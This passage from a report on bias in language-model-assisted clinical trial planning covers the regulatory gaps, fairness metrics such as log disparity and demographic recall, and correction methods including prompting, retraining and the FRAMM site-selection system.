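ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), goes further in principle by advising teams not to exclude groups unnecessarily and to choose participants who represent the people the treatment is meant to benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Drug Development Lifecycle* notes that the guideline explicitly encourages innovative trial designs and digital technologies.

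Regulators' documents on AI concentrate on models whose output supports a regulatory decision. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks sponsors to judge a model's risk by how much it influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be. The guidance excludes uses that only make operations more efficient, such as drafting a submission, if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. If a model's figures determine who enrols in a trial, they can affect how reliable the results are for other patients, which is an argument for applying the guidance to them, though a sponsor could easily regard help with a protocol as drafting.

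The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar approach in its September 2024 reflection paper. The agency expects much fuller documentation when AI in a trial poses a high risk to patients or strongly influences a regulatory decision. Like the FDA's draft, the paper is not binding.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't list trial planning as a high-risk use. Its duties for high-risk systems will start no earlier than December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

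### Checks after enrolment

The US results-reporting rule, 42 CFR 11.48, covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except those at the earliest stages. Investigators generally have to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They must report participants' age and sex and any other baseline measure they used to analyse the main outcome, but race and ethnicity only if they collected them under the protocol.

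If a model's list omitted race and nobody added it, the investigators could comply with the rule by stating that they had not collected it, and readers would at least see the gap. The registry has no such standard entry for education or income, so readers would not see that they were missing. The rule also does not require investigators to compare the participants with the target population.

The CONSORT 2025 checklist similarly includes a table of baseline characteristics and a discussion of the trial's limitations, including how widely the results apply. A reader could see from the table that a diabetes trial had enrolled 35% women, and could look up the share of women among people with diabetes. It would be much harder to find out why the trial enrolled that share, because the checklist has no item on whether the planners used a language model. The CONSORT-AI extension covers trials that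 test an AI system as an intervention, but not trials designed with the help of one.

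## Ways to detect and correct the skew

Formulas for detecting unrepresentative trials predate CTBench. *Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics* (Qi, Cahan and colleagues, 2021) compared trial participants with national survey data. Kristin Bennett, one of its co-authors, later co-wrote the 2025 paper by Neehal and colleagues, which left bias detection to future work. Researchers have applied such formulas to finished trials and artificial patients, but rarely to a language model's plan for a trial. There is even less evidence on corrections, and in one experiment the attempted correction replaced an error with a larger one.

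### Checking a variable list

F1 can't tell a list without race from a list without cholesterol. One repair is to calculate recall on the demographic and social variables alone:

demographic recall = demographic and social variables matched ÷ demographic and social variables in the reference list

Recall can be calculated separately for demographic variables using only the lists that CTBench already compares, once someone decides which variables count as demographic. ACCORD's reference list has five: age, gender, race, ethnicity and region of enrolment. Demographic recall well below recall for all variables would be a warning sign.

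However, demographic recall still compares the model's answer with past trials, so leaving out education doesn't lower the score if the original record left it out too. To catch such omissions, the team writes a required minimum list of what every trial of this kind should record before running the model, and a program reports any items missing from the model's answer. The table applies both checks to the four possible ACCORD lists from the earlier F1 example, with a minimum list of age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income.

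| Suggested list for ACCORD | Ordinary recall | Demographic recall | Minimum list covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 reference variables | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 6 |
| The same without race and ethnicity | 0.82 | 0.60 | 2 of 6 |
| The same without cholesterol and triglycerides | 0.82 | 1.00 | 4 of 6 |
| All 11 plus education, income and insurance status | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

Even the reference list doesn't meet the six-item minimum, and the three model-written lists printed in the CTBench papers would cover only three of the six items.

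Average recall can hide a variable that the model consistently omits. A model that always suggested four of ACCORD's five demographic variables but never ethnicity would still have a demographic recall of 0.80. Reporting how often the model suggests each variable would reveal the omission. The minimum list can catch only omissions of variables that someone thought to include. It also needs to define each variable, because otherwise "race" would pass with any set of categories.

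Expert review deals with the opposite problem, sensible suggestions that the score counts as errors. Reviewers read the suggestions that matched nothing and mark the ones worth recording, which gives a fairer precision:

adjusted precision = (matches + accepted suggestions) ÷ all suggestions

The last list in the table has an ordinary precision of 11/14, or 0.79. If the reviewers accept education but reject income and insurance status, precision rises to 12/14, or 0.86. The experts in the CTBench study judged unmatched suggestions similarly and often disagreed, so a team would need several reviewers and a rule for settling disputes. Reviewers should also write their own lists before they see the model's, because people who are shown an incomplete list tend to underestimate what is missing.

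The CTBench papers report neither demographic recall nor a minimum-list check. Both would be cheap to add.

### Comparing a cohort profile with real patients

A team can compare the numbers in a cohort profile with disease statistics from a survey or registry. The simplest measure is misrepresentation, which Docking and colleagues reported for invented patients. It is a group's share in the profile minus its real share. If a profile has 90% men and the real share is 50%, misrepresentation is +40 percentage points for men and −40 for women. Docking and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced their 20-point limit with 10 or 30 points.

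A gap in percentage points says little about small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the profile leaves it out entirely, the misrepresentation is only −5. Qi and colleagues' main measure, log disparity, compares odds instead:

odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

log disparity = ln(odds in the profile) − ln(odds in the target population)

In the example, the odds for men are 9 in the profile and 1 among real patients, so the log disparity is ln 9, or +2.20. For women it is −2.20.

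The measure comes from a US employment guideline that employers should select people from one group at no less than 80% of the rate for others. Qi and colleagues proved that the ratio of the two odds equals the ratio of the two groups' chances of entering the trial. In a trial that matched this profile, a woman with the disease would be one-ninth as likely as a man to take part. They call a group under-represented when the natural log of the odds ratio is below ln 0.8 (−0.22), and highly under-represented when it is below ln 0.6 (−0.51).

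Their other measure, normalised parity, divides the gap in shares by the variance of the group's membership in the target population:

normalised parity = (profile share − target share) ÷ [target share × (1 − target share)]

For men in the example, this is 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or +1.6. The two measures nearly agree when the gap is small and diverge as it grows. If a group is missing, log disparity is minus infinity, while normalised parity stays finite.

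| Group | Profile or trial | Target | Misrepresentation | Log disparity | Normalised parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, profile with 90% men | 10% | 50% | −40 | −2.20 | −1.60 |
| Women, hypothetical diabetes trial | 35% | 50% | −15 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Black patients, cancer trial in the earlier example | 3% | 12% | −9 | −1.48 | −0.85 |
| Women, ACCORD | 38.6% | 44.5% | −6 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

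The groups in the second and third rows would pass a 20-point limit, but log disparity puts both in the worst category. Log disparity seems the better check for cohort profiles, particularly for small groups.

*Quantifying representativeness in RCTs using ML fairness metrics* (Qi, 2021) has public data and code, so a trial team could run the same calculation of representativeness on a model's predicted baseline characteristics.

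Many studies of invented patients also use the chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the gap between observed and expected counts. If a model invents 100 patients and 90 are men instead of the expected 50, the squared gaps divided by the expected counts add up to 40²/50 + 40²/50 = 64. With two groups, anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. But the result depends heavily on the number of patients. A share of 51% men would be significant among 10,000 patients, while even 70% would not be significant among ten. Huang and colleagues therefore paired the test with a separate measure of the direction and size of each gap.

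The test also requires counts, which a profile that gives only "90% men" doesn't have. Qi and colleagues run a similar test first and treat any group without a significant gap as representative. That makes sense for enrolled participants, but a planned percentage isn't a random sample, so a team checking a plan should skip the test and look at the gap.

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a skew. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) applied log disparity to artificial records from an older kind of generator. In one dataset, based on a survey of how Americans spend their time, the shares looked fair for age and sex separately, but women aged 75 and over were under-represented. A profile that gives only "50% women" and "20% over 75" can't reveal this, so the team should ask for figures for age and sex combined.

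An incomplete variable list can make the comparison impossible. Qi and colleagues found a log disparity of −0.46 in ACCORD for people who had not finished high school. They could calculate it only because the trial's investigators had recorded education, which is missing from CTBench's list for the same trial.

### Choosing the threshold and the target

Log disparity is easier to judge when converted back into shares. If half of patients are women, the warning starts below 44.4% women and the severe warning below 37.5%. For a group that makes up 12% of patients, the limits are 9.8% and 7.6%.

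Any fixed limit will treat some nearly identical cases differently. Women had a log disparity of −0.25 in ACCORD and −0.21 in ALLHAT, a large blood-pressure trial, so only ACCORD gets a warning. Bhanot and colleagues used stricter limits of ln 0.9 and ln 0.8, which would flag both trials. A team could instead derive the limit from the harm a skew would cause. If the treatment's benefit differs by 6 percentage points between men and women, and the team will tolerate an error of half a percentage point in the average benefit, the share of women can be off by about 8 percentage points. However, the difference in benefit is usually unknown before the trial.

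The choice of target matters at least as much. Veenhuizen and O'Malley compared invented patients with a census, while Liu and colleagues used national figures for each disease. For ACCORD, Qi and colleagues used people who reported having diabetes in a 2015–2016 US health survey, 44.5% of whom were women. If they had used a general population that is half women, ACCORD's log disparity would have been −0.46 instead of −0.25.

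Neither comparison accounts for the trial's entry rules. Adults under 45 had a log disparity of −4.21 in ACCORD, but the trial sought people with heart disease or extra risk factors for it, who tend to be older. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a group may be scarce for legitimate reasons like this. A team needs to compare a profile with eligible patients to see whether the prediction is skewed given the rules, and with all patients to see whether the rules themselves narrow the trial. A profile can match the eligible patients perfectly even when the rules exclude most older people without good reason.

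### Changed details and repeated runs

A counterfactual test needs no disease statistics. The tester runs the same prompt twice with one demographic detail changed and compares the answers. Omar and colleagues describe one such study, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the racial context.

For a trial plan, the tester might change "city hospitals" to "rural clinics" and see whether the model's list of baseline variables changes. Some changes are correct, such as adding menopausal status when "adults" becomes "women". A difference with no medical or practical reason is a warning sign. A model can still pass this test if it makes the same mistake for both versions, such as leaving out income or predicting that 90% of participants will be men.

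The result also depends on the temperature setting. Neehal and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed to make their results reproducible, and they lacked the resources for repeated runs. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so a model with a 55% tendency toward an answer can produce the same output as one with a 95% tendency.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of listing race for the city trial and a 55% chance for the rural one. At temperature zero it lists race for both, so the test finds no difference. In 20 runs of each at a temperature of 1, race would appear about 19 times for the city trial and 11 times for the rural one. The difference matters even to a team that always works at temperature zero, because a slightly different trial description could push the 55% below 50%, and the model would then leave race out.

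Repeated sampling means running the request many times and counting the answers, as the studies of invented patients did. Docking and colleagues also checked for repetition and found that fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of cases they compared were near-duplicates. Smaller samples leave more doubt. If a variable never appears in 20 runs, the model might still list it up to 14% of the time.

### Changing the examples or the prompt

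A team could keep older, unrepresentative trials out of the prompt by rejecting retrieved examples whose variable list falls short of the minimum or whose participants differ too much from the target population. Neehal and colleagues did not test this, and requiring some variables, such as education, would leave almost no examples to retrieve. Adding the missing row to a good example would be more practical than searching for a trial that already has it.

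Reweighting the examples so that more representative trials count for more cannot move the average outside the range of those trials. If three past trials enrolled 20%, 30% and 40% women, no weighted average of them can exceed 40%. A team that knows the true share of women is 50% would do better to use that figure directly.

A trial team can try to correct the skew by supplying prevalence figures in the prompt. The team looks up each group's share of patients, gives the model the numbers and their source, and checks that the profile reproduces them. Zhu and colleagues found that chatbots answered questions about disease frequency more accurately when given reference documents, but their study didn't ask for cohort profiles. It is also unclear what the model adds here, since a spreadsheet can copy percentages more reliably.

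Researchers have also rarely given models reference material when asking them to invent patients. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies in which models wrote teaching cases. In 59 of them, the model received no reference material. Docking and colleagues suggest showing a model the patients it has already written so that it can correct the balance as it goes, but they haven't tested the idea.

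Asking for more variety is easier and can go badly wrong. Andrew and Montalbano (2025), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, tested a method called self-prompting on the free version of ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. They asked for an exam-style case of a disease, including the patient's demographics.
2. They asked how common the disease was outside the group historically associated with it.
3. They asked for a new case "given the above information".

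They generated ten cases at the first step and ten at the third, in March 2024 and again in May. The table gives the share of patients from the associated group.

| Condition | Associated group | First request | After self-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell anaemia | African descent | 100% | 25% |
| Cystic fibrosis | White | 100% | 20% |
| Tay-Sachs disease | Ashkenazi Jewish | 100% | 15% |
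| Beta-thalassaemia | Mediterranean | 100% | 0% |
| ALDH2 deficiency (poor breakdown of alcohol) | East Asian | 100% | 90% |

Self-prompting made the patients more racially varied, but their racial mix still didn't match that of real patients. According to the figures that Andrew and Montalbano cite, sickle cell disease affects 1 in 2,070 US newborns overall and 1 in 350 African American newborns. If 12% to 14% of newborns are African American, they account for roughly 71% to 83% of cases. The share of African American patients was 17 to 29 percentage points too high after the first request and 46 to 58 points too low after self-prompting.

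The cystic fibrosis figure may be a misprint, because the paper reports the change as not statistically significant, and a fall from 20 cases out of 20 to four almost certainly would be. The second step also steered the model towards other groups, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a prompt can change the numbers than of whether the model had learned the correct ones.

Other results look more encouraging. Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, of which seven tried a correction, four through prompts and three through debiasing algorithms. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities, but some of these studies counted greater diversity as success, which self-prompting would also have achieved. Xing and Gouliev's explicit instruction to follow the real distribution, described earlier, did not produce representative patients.

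### Retraining the model

The three debiasing algorithms in that review worked on BERT and two related models, which are much older and smaller than today's chatbots, so their results are weak evidence about current models. The correction by Ji and colleagues worked on more recent models and narrowed the racial gaps in trial matching, but it widened some other gaps.

Retraining also requires choosing what to equalise. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* reports that FairPM improved on two measures. Demographic parity compares how often patients in each group get a match, and equal opportunity compares how often suitable patients in each group get one. The two measures can conflict. In the Alzheimer's example from Florida, 41% of women and 32% of men met the entry rules, so a perfect matching program would show a nine-point gap in demographic parity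 and none in equal opportunity. Training it to close that gap would mean rejecting eligible women or matching men who don't qualify.

Developers could reward a model for predicting cohort profiles that stay close to disease statistics. That would require reliable statistics for many diseases, and a team that had them could look up a cohort's likely profile without using the model.

### Choosing trial sites

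A team can also act after the profile is written, when it chooses where to recruit. Theodorou, Glass and colleagues (2024), in *FRAMM*, describe a machine-learning system that ranks possible sites by how many people they are likely to enrol and how diverse those people will be. It uses each site's past diagnoses, prescriptions and trial enrolment, and it can work with incomplete records, which matters because sites with more minority patients are more likely to have gaps in their data. Training rewards the system for a combination of the two aims:

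reward = enrolment score + λ × diversity score

FRAMM, which chooses trial sites, gives more weight to diversity when λ is larger. Theodorou and colleagues trained and tested it on 4,392 past trials from the research company IQVIA. Compared with a system that considered only enrolment, FRAMM raised Hispanic enrolment by up to 14%, Black enrolment by up to 27% and Asian enrolment by up to 60%. In a multiple sclerosis trial, the sites it chose raised the Black share of enrolment from 18.1% to 26.2% and enrolled more people overall.

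These gains come from a simulation. The calculation multiplies each site's enrolment by the site's recorded racial makeup, which assumes that participants match that makeup. One site in the multiple sclerosis example enrolled 23 people, but its recorded makeup includes a group at 0.1%, so the percentages can't describe the participants. If clinics enrol their White patients more readily than others, the real gains would be smaller. The diversity score also covers only race and ethnicity, so FRAMM would not correct a trial with 90% men.

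A deeper problem is the diversity score itself, which is the entropy of the racial mix:

entropy = −(sum over all groups of share × ln share)

Entropy is highest when all six of FRAMM's categories, including "Mixed" and "Others", have equal shares of 16.7%, regardless of who has the disease. A sickle cell trial with a realistic mix of patients would therefore score badly. The method allows other rewards, so developers could replace entropy with a measure of how far the trial's mix is from that of the target population.

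Abbidi and Sinha (2026), in *AI/ML-based strategies for enhancing equity, diversity, and inclusion in randomized clinical trials*, propose using FRAMM within a longer process that audits the data before a trial and monitors enrolment during it. They cite an improvement in minority enrolment of up to 60%, but that figure applies only to Asian participants. They also concede that very few such methods have been tested in ongoing randomised trials.

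### Matching patients or over-sampling small groups

All of these corrections need a target mix of participants, and matching the patient population isn't always best. A matched trial gives the right average effect, but it may include too few people from a small group to draw useful conclusions about them. A trial can instead enrol more of that group than its share of the patient population, then reweight the results to match the population.

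In a trial of 1,000 people matched to the patient population, a group that makes up 12% of patients would have 120 members. Raising that to 300 cuts the standard error of the group's own estimate by about 37%. After reweighting, the standard error of the overall average is only about 7% larger than in the matched trial, if outcomes vary equally within the group and among other patients. That trade seems worthwhile only when there is reason to think the treatment works differently in the group. The group's log disparity would be +1.15, which counts as highly over-represented, so the team has to record that the imbalance was deliberate.

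Requiring equal numbers is harder to defend as a general rule. About 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, so a profile with 50% women would under-represent them by 16 percentage points, a log disparity of −0.66. A model trained or prompted to avoid any association between disease and sex would routinely make this mistake, and its output would look fairer than an accurate profile.

Disease statistics can be skewed as well. Qi and colleagues counted only people who reported having diabetes, so their target misses people with undiagnosed diabetes. If people with poor access to care are more likely to be undiagnosed, a profile that matches the target exactly will include too few of them.
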